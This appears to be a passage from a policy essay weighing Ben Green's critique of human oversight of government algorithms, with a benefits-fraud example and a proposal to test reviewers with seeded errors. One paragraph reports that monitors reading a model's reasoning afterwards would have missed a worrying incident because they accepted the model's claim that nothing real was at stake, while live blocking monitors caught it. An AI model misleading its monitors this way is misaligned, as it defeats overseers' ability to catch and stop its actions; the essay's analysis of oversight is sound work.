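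Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly accuses 100 people of fraud each year, and officials who review the cases clear 20 of them. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the review spares those 20 people a false accusation. But if the public would not have accepted the software without the review, then the review helped cause the other 80 accusations. Green's argument therefore depends on whether a promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. This is plausible for controversial software, but much less so for a tool that sorts the post.

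Recent evidence mostly supports Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. The Microsoft survey also supports his doubts, if busy people are more willing to give up approval. Handing the review to software doesn't automatically help. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the incident it considered most worrying because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour, so oversight can work when it doesn't depend on the system's own explanation of what it is doing.

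Green would replace the reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The strongest reply is that people who approve a system in advance can only judge how it treats people in general. Suppose a database counts a claimant's wages twice because she changed her name. Nobody at a public hearing would have foreseen her case, and she needs someone who can open the file, understand what happened and reverse the decision. A defender of oversight can add that reviewers often fail because agencies give them five minutes and no authority, and that agencies could change this while keeping human review.

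This is a good reason to keep a person she can reach, but that person's presence is not a good reason to approve the software. The agency could test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their normal workload and counting how many they catch. If they catch one in five, the agency should have to defend the software on the basis that 80 of its 100 false accusations a year will stand, rather than assume that its officials will find them all.
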